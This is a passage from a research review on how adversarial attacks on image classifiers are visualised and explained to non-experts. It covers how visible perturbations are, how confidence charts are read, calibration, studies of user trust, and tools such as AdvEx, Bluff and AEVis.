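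The same paper reports classifier accuracy on the same collection of bird photographs. An ordinary ResNet50 classified 73.72% of the clean photographs correctly, but only 0.15% under attack at ε = 1. DenseNet121 fell from 76.88% to 0.05%. An attacker facing an ordinary model therefore has no reason to make the perturbation large enough for most people to see. If a viewer increased ε with a slider, the label would nearly always change long before the noise became visible.

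The result is different for a model trained on attacked images. A ResNet50 with standard adversarial training correctly classified 34.63% of clean bird photographs, 27.79% at ε = 1 and 13.37% at ε = 4. It kept about four-fifths of its clean accuracy under the smallest attack and nearly two-fifths at ε = 4, an attack that most people in the survey detected. With this model, a learner moving the slider would often see the noise before the prediction changed and might conclude that attacks are easy to spot. A teacher using a slider should say whether the model was trained on attacked images.

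This supports part of the worry about digits. People who practise on obvious changes are practising on attacks much stronger than those needed to fool an ordinary photograph classifier. It is not known whether they would become overconfident, or whether a single example at ε = 1 would correct this.

### Same ε, different visibility

These thresholds apply to photographs of birds and one family of attacks. A teacher can't assume they hold for every picture, because a perturbation with the same ε can be obvious in one picture and go unnoticed in another.

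Adding 8 to every colour value in a 224-by-224 photograph makes it slightly brighter. Adding 8 to a random half of the values and subtracting 8 from the rest makes it grainy. The two results look different, but leaving aside values already near 0 or 255, both have an L-infinity distance of 8 and an L2 distance of 8 × √150,528, or about 3,100, from the original.

How visible the perturbation is also depends on the photograph. Grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in foliage. Elsayed and colleagues noticed informally that their attacks exploited dark regions, where a small change in pixel values can look larger to a person.

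In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) credit Sharif and colleagues (2018) with the seminal behavioural study, but consider its conclusions limited because it tested only three distances, L0, L2 and L-infinity. They used human participants to test the whole family these belong to, known as p-norms, and found that none of them fits human perception. Yet 27 of the 32 papers on attacks that they surveyed used a p-norm, and each of those 27 had over 100 citations.

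*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) reached the same conclusion by asking people to rate attacked images. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) shows how the mismatch arises by comparing the many-step attack mentioned above with two attacks that alter an image's colours or textures. When the many-step attack could change pixel values by up to about a third of their range, its preference score fell from 0.497 to 0.332. Strengthening the colour and texture attacks lowered their scores much less, from 0.476 to 0.437 and from 0.433 to 0.406 respectively, and neither drop was statistically significant. A large change can pass as natural variation in the scene if it is smooth or follows the objects.

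Researchers agree less about what should replace the norms. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* recommends measures that engineers already use to judge image quality. Sen and colleagues tested one such measure, structural similarity, and found that it didn't fit human perception either. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) favours LPIPS, which runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Across five established kinds of attack and two of the paper's own, each at three strengths, LPIPS correlated well with how often people noticed the change. Sen and colleagues also tested and rejected a comparison based on a neural network.

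The two results may be compatible, because a measure can rank attacks roughly correctly on average and still be wrong about particular pictures. An average isn't much help to a teacher, whose class will be looking at one picture. Asking a few people who haven't seen the picture whether they notice anything is a better check than any of these formulas.

### Influence without noticing

A perturbation might affect people who don't notice it. Researchers have looked for this effect with forced-choice tasks, in which people must pick an answer even if they notice nothing.

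The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues described earlier, in which 38 people saw images very briefly, was the first of these. In one part, neither answer was correct; a person might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" at ε = 40 and have to press "cat" or "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the answer the attack favoured more often than chance. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for broccoli and cabbages.

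When the correct answer was available, people made more mistakes on attacked images than on images with the same noise turned upside down. In a later analysis, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) estimated that the difference was probably between 4 and 9 percentage points, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.66 (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

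ε was 32 in that part of the experiment, so the noise may simply have covered up useful details. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this by giving 50 other people as long as they liked to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was still 13.5% on attacked images and 8.9% on controls. They concede that covered-up details could explain some of the original effect.

Three later experiments used much smaller perturbations, at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each had between 389 and 396 online participants. They saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like a named thing. The experiments differed in how the researchers had altered the two images.

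| Experiment | The two versions of the photograph | Choices matching the attack, above the 50% expected by chance | Cohen's d at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One perturbed to look more like its true class to the model, one less | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| 3 | One perturbed towards a wrong class, one with the same noise flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
| 4 | One perturbed towards one wrong class, one towards another | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

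The third column gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four values of ε. The bias grew as ε increased.

The result of Experiment 4 is the hardest to explain away. People compared two versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, so they can't just have been picking the sharper or the noisier image. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

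The effect is reliable but very small. At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people picked the image the attack favored 52% of the time, or two more choices in every hundred than expected by chance. A neural network that the attack hadn't directly targeted picked it 85.3% of the time. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single images and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. One reason may be that outlines survive the perturbation. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* reports that when a standard edge detector was run on an attacked image of a panda, the edges were almost intact at small perturbations.

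A fifth experiment held ε at 16 and compared attacks computed from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture, with attacks computed from convolutional networks, which build up from small patches. The 396 participants tended to choose the images made with self-attention networks (d = 0.91). The self-attention perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely. So even influence that people aren't aware of depends on more than ε.

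"Invisible to humans" is literally true of the change in the published panda. It is also a fair description of the changes to the bird photographs at ε = 1, which even people looking for them almost always missed. At ε = 8 it is wrong, at least for people who know what to look for. A change can also affect people who can't point to it, since a perturbation of two levels shifted their choices slightly. A caption would be more accurate if it gave ε and said that most people don't notice the change and still recognise the object.

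## What does a confidence chart tell an untrained reader?

Noise pictures and image comparisons don't show that the model has changed its answer, so most displays also include its confidence scores. These percentages come from a formula, and the height of a bar marked "dog, 71%" depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the picture. Someone who has never heard of a classifier will probably read the bar as they would an opinion poll or a weather forecast.

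### From raw scores to percentages

A classifier first computes one raw score for each class, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the raw scores $z$ into confidence scores $p$. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, and gives a photograph of a cat raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. To turn these scores into percentages, the model takes their exponentials, which are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each by their sum, about 11.2. "Cat" gets 7.39 / 11.2, or 66%. An attacker then alters the photograph.

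| Image | Raw scores (cat, dog, truck) | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Altered | 1.2, 2.4, 0.1 | 21% | 71% | 7% |
| Altered, with raw scores doubled | 2.4, 4.8, 0.2 | 8% | 91% | 1% |

The attack leaves the raw score for "truck" at 0.1, but the truck bar falls from 10% to 7% because the total has grown. A reader could easily conclude that the altered picture looks less like a truck to the model.

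The last two rows have the same picture and answer, yet one chart shows 71% and the other 91%. The ratio between two bars depends on the gap between their raw scores. "Dog" leads "cat" by 1.2, which makes its bar 3.3 times as tall, and doubling the gap to 2.4 makes it 11 times as tall. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes temperature scaling, in which engineers deliberately rescale the raw scores by dividing them all by one number, chosen using a separate set of examples. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's accuracy does too. Two models could therefore give the same answer for every image and still produce very different charts.

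Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores, so adding 10 to all three leaves the percentages unchanged. Unless the designers included a class for "none of these", the percentages for cat, dog and truck still add up to 100% when the photograph shows a teapot.

### Ways to draw the scores

AdvEx draws a pair of bars for every class, one from before the attack and one from after, and shows the exact difference when the user hovers over them. In the example, this design would show that "dog" was already in second place and that most of its gain came from "cat". The design only works with a few classes. AdvEx accepts at most 12, because it gives each class a colour and people can't reliably tell more than 12 colours apart. For ImageNet, the chart would need 2,000 bars, nearly all of them too short to see. Even in a small chart, a score can grow a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, while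 both bars look like zero.

Paired bars also need a mark on the correct class. Users of AdvEx sometimes had trouble telling whether the attack had caused a misclassification or the model had already got the image wrong. One expert suggested showing the original and current predictions together.

Showing only the top few classes saves space, but it can omit the original image's score for the class that wins after the perturbation, as the panda figure does with "gibbon". A chart with the top three classes for each image can have the same problem if the two lists differ. The designer can fix this by showing every class from either list for both images, with one more bar for all the others combined. For the original panda photograph, the classes other than "panda" add up to 42.3%.

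A chart of changes in percentage points would show −44 for "cat", +47 for "dog" and −3 for "truck". It makes the changes obvious but leaves out the scores before and after. In this example, a fall of 44 points from 66% changes the label, but the same fall from 98% would leave "cat" at 54%, and it would still be the model's answer. Readers may also take the 47-point rise in the "dog" score as a 47% increase, when the score nearly triples.

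A curve of confidence against ε has a line for each class and shows where the label changes. If the raw scores in the example moved steadily from their original to their altered values as ε grew, the lines for "cat" and "dog" would cross a little under halfway, at about 45%. Doubling all the raw scores would make the lines steeper but leave the crossing at the same ε. The curve is therefore the best of these designs for showing how large a change is needed to fool the model. However, it describes only one image and one attack, and an untrained person first has to learn what ε is. It can also look more precise than it is. AdvEx's demonstration of the fast gradient sign method uses only four values of ε, from 0 to 0.03 in steps of 0.01, so a curve drawn through them could place the crossing only to within about 2.5 levels on the 0–255 scale.

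The bars can also reveal something about how an attack works. You and colleagues asked seven experts to try AdvEx with the fast gradient sign method and with ZOO (Zeroth Order Optimization), an attack that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. One expert said the bars can show learners that ZOO "pushes instances just past the decision boundary." This follows from what ZOO tries to minimise:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

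The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second, weighted by $c$, measures how far the attack is from succeeding. Once the label has flipped, pushing further makes the change larger for little or no benefit, so ZOO tends to stop near the boundary. In the example it might finish with "dog" at 46% and "cat" at 44%. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of fixed length, which can end well past the boundary. ZOO's bar is shorter because the method was designed to keep the change small, but a reader comparing 46% with 71% would probably call it the weaker attack.

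### Is confidence the chance of being right?

An untrained reader is most likely to misread "dog, 71%" as a 71% chance that the picture shows a dog. That reading would be reasonable for ordinary pictures if the model were calibrated, meaning that its confidence scores matched how often it was right. Nizri and colleagues give the example of an overconfident weather model that forecasts rain with 90% confidence when only 70% of such days turn out to be rainy. Modern neural networks are often overconfident too.

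To check calibration, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated model follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps in one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

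Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model scores 60 of 100 images at about 90% but gets only 80% of them right, and scores the other 40 at about 60% and gets 60% of them right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Calibration brings a model's scores closer to its actual accuracy without making it noticeably better at its task. Nizri and colleagues recalibrated a rain-forecasting network and reduced its error from 0.089 to 0.008, while its accuracy stayed just below 80%.

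Calibration doesn't protect against attacks either. It describes an average over images like those used to check it, and an attacker looks for exceptions. The fast gradient sign method lowers the correct class's score, which raises the others, and nothing in its formula stops this once the label changes. A model could be right about 99% of the ordinary images that it scores at 99%, yet wrong about every attacked image with that score. Temperature scaling could lower the 91% score for "dog" on the attacked cat image to 71%, but the answer would still be "dog", and the bars for clean images would shrink as well.

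People may also take a high score as proof that nothing is wrong. In the panda example, the model labelled the original image correctly with 57.7% confidence and the altered image incorrectly with 99.3%. The top score rose by more than 40 points, so an attack doesn't have to lower the model's confidence. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary might lower the top score, but so might fog, blur or an unusual camera angle. Outside a lesson, there is usually no "before" bar for comparison. Someone checking the output of a security camera sees one score for one image and can't tell whether it has fallen.

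### How people use confidence scores

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how untrained people interpret a confidence chart of an attack. You and colleagues measured what 12 novice learners gained from AdvEx as a whole, and suggest that the learners found it easy to use partly because they were already familiar with confidence scores. The best evidence about lay readers comes from studies of people taking advice from AI systems that make ordinary mistakes.

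*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment on showing people a model's confidence. In it, 72 online workers predicted people's incomes with a model's help, and were told how many times out of 10 the model would be correct. The workers trusted the model more when its confidence was above 80%, but their final predictions were no more accurate. One reason may be that people can correct a model's mistakes only if they have knowledge the model lacks.

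Results are mixed on whether the score helps more with images, which people can judge for themselves. In a 2022 experiment by Barbosa and colleagues, summarised by Nizri and colleagues, people saw class probabilities for pictures of animals. The probabilities didn't significantly improve how well people's trust matched the model's performance, and sometimes made people more sceptical.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, ran a much larger experiment with 600 online participants. Each labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 12 of which the researchers had heavily corrupted with effects such as blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top class with its score, its top ten classes with their scores, or a prediction set. A prediction set is a list of classes that gets longer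 when the model is less certain. The researchers built theirs to include the correct class 95% of the time on average. On normal photographs, people were less accurate with prediction sets than with the top-class or top-ten displays. On corrupted photographs, where the scores were less reliable, the sets offered some advantage. People tended to rely too much on predictions even when the scores were poorly calibrated. They were willing to pay about the same for each display.

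The 95% guarantee wouldn't hold for attacked images. It covers new images drawn from the same source as the ones used to build the sets, and attacked images don't come from that source.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effect of misleading confidence, which also occurs in a successful attack like the panda. In the study, 184 adults solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice expressed high, medium or low confidence in words. The researchers called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after calibrated advice, but by only 2 points after advice with misleading confidence.

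The second group of puzzles included wrong answers given with high confidence. The study's measure of how readily people gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion was 0.46 for high-confidence suggestions, 0.14 for low and 0.07 for medium. People also rated confident advice as more useful. These results suggest that an untrained person would tend to believe "gibbon, 99.3%" if they couldn't see the photograph well. However, the researchers called individual answers calibrated, while engineers use the word for a whole set of predictions, and even a perfectly calibrated system will sometimes be confidently wrong. Everyone also solved the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference could come from which puzzles had which kind of advice.

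By contrast, an earlier study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI model appeared more confident than it was. Fregosi and colleagues attribute this to people's limited ability to interpret probabilities, and argue that the same exaggeration can do harm in demanding tasks. Exaggerated scores can help when people give good advice too little weight, but they wouldn't help someone looking at an attacked image, where the model's advice is wrong.

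### Can people learn to correct the score?

Experience with a model can change how people read its confidence scores. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 online participants 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after each trial whether they had judged correctly.

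| How the confidence scores behaved | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: higher when right, centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: higher when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw them were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% did that badly.

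Li and Steyvers also estimated what people believed at the start. They modelled the accuracy a person expects, $v$, as a function of the AI's stated confidence, $c$:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly the person responds to the score. At the average starting values, $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, a person would expect an AI that states 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. For the attacked cat, they would read 71% as about a 77% chance of being right, but the AI's answer is wrong because the picture still shows a cat. Individuals varied widely, so these figures describe an average reader.

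The experiment made learning easier than it would usually be. The scores for right and wrong answers overlapped so little that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of trials correctly, and participants got immediate feedback. Someone who sees the panda figure once in a news story gets no feedback. Experience with clean images might even make people's judgments worse, because they learn to trust tall bars. A teacher could mix clean and attacked images, ask pupils to judge whether each answer is right from its bars alone, and then reveal the photograph.

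Recalibrating the model seems to make less difference to readers. Nizri and colleagues recruited 150 non-experts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and another 175 to decide whether to approve loans. Each person saw 20 cases with predictions from one of five versions of the system. Calibration alone did not change people's stated trust or how closely their decisions followed the predictions.

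Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated percentages for how people tend to perceive them. They used a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, in which people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. With the researchers' settings, people would perceive 90% as about 79% and 10% as about 17%, so the adjustment moves the displayed numbers towards 0% or 100%. This might be useful in a forecast, but on a chart of an attack it would exaggerate scores that are often already too high.

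### Pupils and probabilities

*LUCY-learn* (Millar and Blackwell, 2025) describes an iPad app that introduces school pupils to a classifier's probabilities using satellite images of the area around their school. The app covers ordinary classification and doesn't include attacks.

The first of its four classifiers uses only colour. It samples up to 100 pixels, treats greenish ones as forest and bluish ones as river, and shows the resulting probabilities in a ring chart. It can label a picture of a river "forest" because the green banks take up more pixels than the water. Pupils can select a slice of the chart to highlight the pixels that produced its percentage. A neural network's chart looks much the same, but pupils can't trace a slice back to particular pixels in this way.

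Another classifier scores images by how much they resemble a school. The app sorts the images into ten bars by score, with an example picture under each, and a slider sets the score at which the label becomes "school". Pupils used it to discuss whether missing a school would be worse than wrongly labelling another building as one. The slider could also help explain attacks that stop just past the decision boundary, since it shows that a tiny change in score can flip the label.

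Millar tried the app in single lessons with seven Year 12 pupils (aged 16–17) studying further mathematics and 17 Year 10 pupils (aged 14–15) of mixed ability. Pupils answered an open question before and after the lesson, and the researchers sorted the answers into four levels. After the lesson, all the Year 12 pupils mentioned probability or the workings of neural networks. Answers improved on 11 of the 15 Year 10 questionnaires. Only seven of the Year 10 pupils had attempted the question before the lesson and 11 did afterwards, so some of the improvement came from pupils who had left it blank the first time.

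The study had no comparison group, and pupils in both classes doubted that they could apply what they had learned. Year 10 pupils were asked how a computer works out what is in a picture, and many of their answers were about colour. Nobody tested whether pupils could read an unfamiliar chart of probabilities, or whether they thought a high probability guaranteed a correct answer. Other classroom tools use the score more playfully, such as Breakable Machine, which has a confidence leaderboard.

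### When the model answers in sentences

A vision-language model answers a question about a picture in text, so it has no fixed list of classes to chart. Asked what is in the panda photograph, it might reply "a panda sitting in the grass". The model still uses softmax, but to score candidates for the next word or piece of a word from a vocabulary of many thousands. A chart of those scores would mix up what the model recognised with how it phrased the answer. For example, "dog" and "puppy" would split the same 100%, even when either would be correct.

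A teacher can bring back the bars by asking a closed question, such as whether the picture shows a cat, a dog or a truck, and comparing the scores for those three words. But that hides any other answer the model might have given. The teacher can also ask the same question 20 times and chart how often each answer appears. This is easy to explain to an untrained person, but the results depend on how much randomness the software allows, much as softmax bars depend on scaling.

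The simplest replacement is to ask the model how confident it is. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tests this with a text-only puzzle. A stamp is hidden in a yellow, white or black case, and the model is asked whether it is in the yellow one. One version of the puzzle rules out the white and black cases, so the answer is certain. The other rules out only the black case, so the stamp could be in the yellow or the white one. The model rates its confidence from 1 to 5, and the researchers begin its reply with the word "Confidence" so that the rating comes next. If the ratings are meaningful, the second version should get a lower rating than the first.

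Photographs rarely allow such a clean test. A rating of 4 out of 5 also has no second bar, so a reader can't see which answer came second or whether "gibbon" gained confidence that "panda" lost. The model produces its rating from the same altered image as its answer, so an attack could distort both.

Readers don't agree on what such a rating means either. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of confidence indicators in chatbots, some participants took confidence to mean the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it measured agreement among sources, and some took it as evidence that the AI had already checked its answer. This last reading is especially risky with an attacked image, because readers may treat a high score as a guarantee that the answer is right. High confidence made people's first judgements of an answer somewhat more favourable. After they learned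 whether the answer was correct, their trust fell more sharply for a confident wrong answer than for a hesitant right one.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explanations of the AI's uncertainty made no difference to their overall confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions together with an AI, the AI's confidence wasn't a strong predictor of whether they switched answers, and its effect depended heavily on the quality of the accompanying explanation. A confidence score may therefore matter less when the model also gives reasons, and a fluent explanation of why the panda is a gibbon could persuade readers more than a high confidence score.

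Several participants in the chatbot study wanted to know what the confidence scores were based on. One suggested highlighting the uncertain part of an answer instead of scoring the whole reply. Ideally, this would highlight "gibbon" in "a gibbon sitting in the grass", but after a strong attack "gibbon" could score as highly as "grass" and so might not be highlighted.

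## Can a display show why the model is fooled?

One of the teachers interviewed by You and colleagues pointed out that comparing the two images doesn't explain the model's mistake. Noise pictures and confidence charts don't explain it either, because they leave out the layers of calculation between the altered pixels and the new scores.

Some designers animate the attack step by step, plot images as dots that move between classes, draw the neurons that respond, or colour the parts of the image that influenced the answer. These displays mostly concern how particular images got the wrong label, not why neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks at all, which researchers still disagree about.

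### Stepping through the attack

A step-by-step display runs the attack on one image and shows each stage. For the fast gradient sign method, the stages are the model's scores, the loss, the gradient, its signs, the multiplication by ε and the altered image. AdvEx has a view like this. The display is accurate because every number comes from a real run, but viewers need to know what a loss and a gradient are.

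The ZOO attack may be easier to animate for untrained people. With access only to the model's inputs and outputs, it has to estimate each entry of the gradient by changing one colour value slightly:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $f$ measures how far the attack is from succeeding, $h$ is a small number, and $e_i$ means that only value $i$ changes. Viewers can follow the method without calculus. The attacker tries raising one value a little and lowering it a little, and checks which change brings the model closer to the wrong answer. Doing this once for every value in a 32-by-32 colour photograph takes 6,144 runs of the model, so an animation would have to skip most of them.

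Both animations show how the attacker found the perturbation, but not why the model responds to it. A viewer might learn that making one pixel of fur slightly redder lowers the score for "panda". To find out why, they would have to follow that pixel's effect through every layer.

### Images as moving dots

A scatter plot shows many images at once, each as a dot. To make one, the designer records the numbers that the model's second-to-last layer produces for each image. Images that the model processes similarly get similar lists of numbers. A program then reduces each list to two coordinates.

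Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which the lists vary most and keeps the top two. Another common method, t-SNE, calculates how likely each pair of images is to be neighbours, then arranges the dots on a flat plot to match those probabilities as closely as possible.

*AdvAttackVis* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser-based system with plots like these for people who use deep learning, especially beginners. Users train a neural network to generate perturbations, then attack a classifier of handwritten digits. One plot shows the original digits in clear clusters, and the other shows the attacked digits jumbled together. Viewers have to understand that in both plots a dot's colour shows the true digit, meaning what a person would call the image, while its position comes from the model.

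Flat plots inevitably distort distances. The layer before the scores in this digit classifier produces 200 numbers per image, but the plot positions each image with only two. Ten classes that were all equally different from one another would need nine dimensions, but on a flat page at most three points can all be the same distance apart. Some classes will therefore look similar only because two dimensions can't preserve all the distances between them.

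If an attack shifts an image mainly in directions that a PCA plot leaves out, the image's dot hardly moves, even though the label changes. With t-SNE, a dot can also move when its own image hasn't changed, because its position depends on all the other images. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) showed that the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them may mean nothing, and that even random data can form clumps.

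This weakens one of Ding and colleagues' examples. Two images of the digit 5 lie close together before the attack and far apart afterwards, which they take as evidence that the perturbations changed the images' features significantly. The perturbations probably did change them significantly, since the labels changed, but the distance on the page doesn't measure how much. The distance between the two full lists of numbers would be better evidence.

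The plot also leaves out the boundaries between classes, because they are defined by the final layer in the full space. A dot can sit among the 6s and still have the label "9". An untrained person would probably think the plot was wrong.

### Diagrams of neuron pathways

Each neuron in an image classifier responds to some pattern, such as a curve, a patch of fur or a wheel, and passes a number to the next layer. A pathway diagram shows the most important neurons as nodes and the strongest connections as lines. A large network has too many neurons to draw, so which ones appear depends on how the diagram's designers define "important".

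*Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) ranks neurons by how strongly they respond. The web tool uses InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, the model in the panda figure. It records a neuron's strongest response anywhere in each image, then takes the median over each group of images. In each layer, it keeps the top ten neurons for ordinary images of each class and the top five for each of ten attack strengths.

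Colours show the role of each neuron. Green neurons matter only for the original class, blue ones only for the class the attacker wants, and orange ones for both. Red neurons matter only for images that the attack has successfully changed. Users can hover over a neuron to see a computer-generated image and cropped photographs that strongly excite it.

In one example, the attack makes the model label pandas as armadillos. The diagram shows increased activity in a neuron that responds to round brown birds, then in neurons that respond to scales and bumps. In another example, the attack makes the model label diamondback snakes as vine snakes, partly through neurons that respond to blue things, although vine snakes are green.

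Das and colleagues also found that weak attacks used more red neurons than strong ones (28 against 9 for the snakes, and 29 against 8 for the pandas). They conclude that a weak attack combines many unrelated patterns. This may be right, but each group contains only successful attacks, and weak attacks presumably succeed on fewer images. The difference may therefore partly reflect which images were easy to attack.

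A strong response doesn't prove that a neuron affected the answer. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, where the most active neuron detected the ball. Bluff's medians should filter out an object that appears in only one photograph, but they can't filter out a pattern that regularly accompanies an attack without contributing to it. A more direct test would be to switch a neuron off and check whether the label changes back, a feature Das and colleagues planned to add.

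Liu and colleagues built AEVis, a tool for machine-learning experts, around a stricter definition. It looks for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the model's prediction:

$$N^{*} = \underset{N_s \subseteq N}{\arg\min}\; \big(p(x) - p(x; N_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|N_s|^2$$

Here $p(x)$ is the normal prediction, $p(x; N_s)$ is the prediction using only the neurons in the set $N_s$, and λ (lambda) controls the penalty on large sets. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so AEVis approximates the answer one layer at a time.

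In the main example, the model labels an attacked panda image as a guenon monkey. The early layers respond almost identically to the clean and attacked images. The responses diverge at a layer where neurons that detect a black patch, such as a panda's ear, respond only to the clean image. An expert using AEVis attributed the "monkey" label to a dark strip with a bright strip on each side, which resembles a guenon's face.

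Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the tool in a second paper, also called *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They draw the clean panda, the attacked panda and a monkey as streams, and the attacked panda's stream leaves the clean panda's and joins the monkey's. When the same expert re-examined the panda, he noticed that the dark strip was also in the clean image, where it had not triggered the monkey neurons, so the strip alone couldn't explain the mistake. He traced the mistake further back to a small region where the noise seemed to make the model detect an eye. The first explanation had sounded convincing, and a member of the public would have had no way to find the problem with it.

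The panda streams also make the process look tidier than it usually is. Cao and colleagues tested how often an attacked image moves steadily away from its original class and towards the wrong one through all of the last eight layers. Across 100 classes, this happened for only about 4% of attacked images when they compared each with its most similar image from the wrong class. The test is strict, and an earlier method reached about 1%.

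Neurons can have overlapping roles, so AEVis may select different ones for the same image. Cao and colleagues reduce this randomness by favouring neurons that the compared images share. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) that both AEVis and Bluff can still give "volatile interpretations".

Li and colleagues examine every neuron in the last convolutional layer rather than pathways. In their clearest example, an attack makes the model label a plane as a car. One neuron normally responds to the wheels of planes and another to the wheels of cars. After the attack, the first stops responding and the second responds to the plane's wheels. An untrained person could follow this explanation, but only after an expert had picked two neurons out of 512 and worked out what each one does.

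### Heat maps of influence

AdvAttackVis also draws heat maps of the areas that influenced the model's answer, using a method called Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of its digit classifier produces 64 small grids, or feature maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much it affects the score of a chosen class, then adds them up:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

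Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid, $Z$ is its number of cells, and $y^c$ is the model's output for class $c$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which removes areas that count against the class. The grids are coarser than the image, so the result looks like a mosaic.

In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the bright cells follow the outline of a clean 0. After the attack, they become denser in the upper left. Ding and colleagues conclude that the model shifted its attention there and therefore gave the wrong answer.

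However, their method draws the attacked digit's map for whichever class the model now predicts. If the model classifies an attacked 6 as a 9, the original image's map presumably shows support for "6" and the attacked image's map support for "9". Those maps would probably differ even if both came from the original image. A fairer display would show the maps for "6" and "9" on both images.

The choice of examples is another problem. The attack succeeded on all but seven of 2,075 digits, usually with high confidence in the wrong answer, but Ding and colleagues examined the maps of ten successful attacks with low confidence. Without maps for the seven failures, or for random noise of the same size, it is hard to tell whether the shifts were related to the attack's success.

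Heat maps can also stay the same when the answer changes. AdvAttackVis rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose a map has values of 8 and 4 in two areas and 0 elsewhere, and an attack reduces them to 0.8 and 0.4. The support for the class has fallen by 90%, but after rescaling, both maps show 1 and 0.5.

*Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) describes small perturbations that change the heat map but not the label. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Xinyang Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes perturbations that change the label while keeping the map close to the original. A viewer therefore can't take a normal-looking map as proof that an image is safe, or a strange one as proof of an attack.

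### Who tried these tools

| Tool | Intended users | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | Everyone, according to its design goals | Informal positive feedback from researchers, students and collaborators |
| AEVis, 2018 | Machine-learning experts | Case studies with two experts who had helped set its requirements |
| AEVis, 2020 | Machine-learning experts | Automated tests and a case study with one of the same experts |
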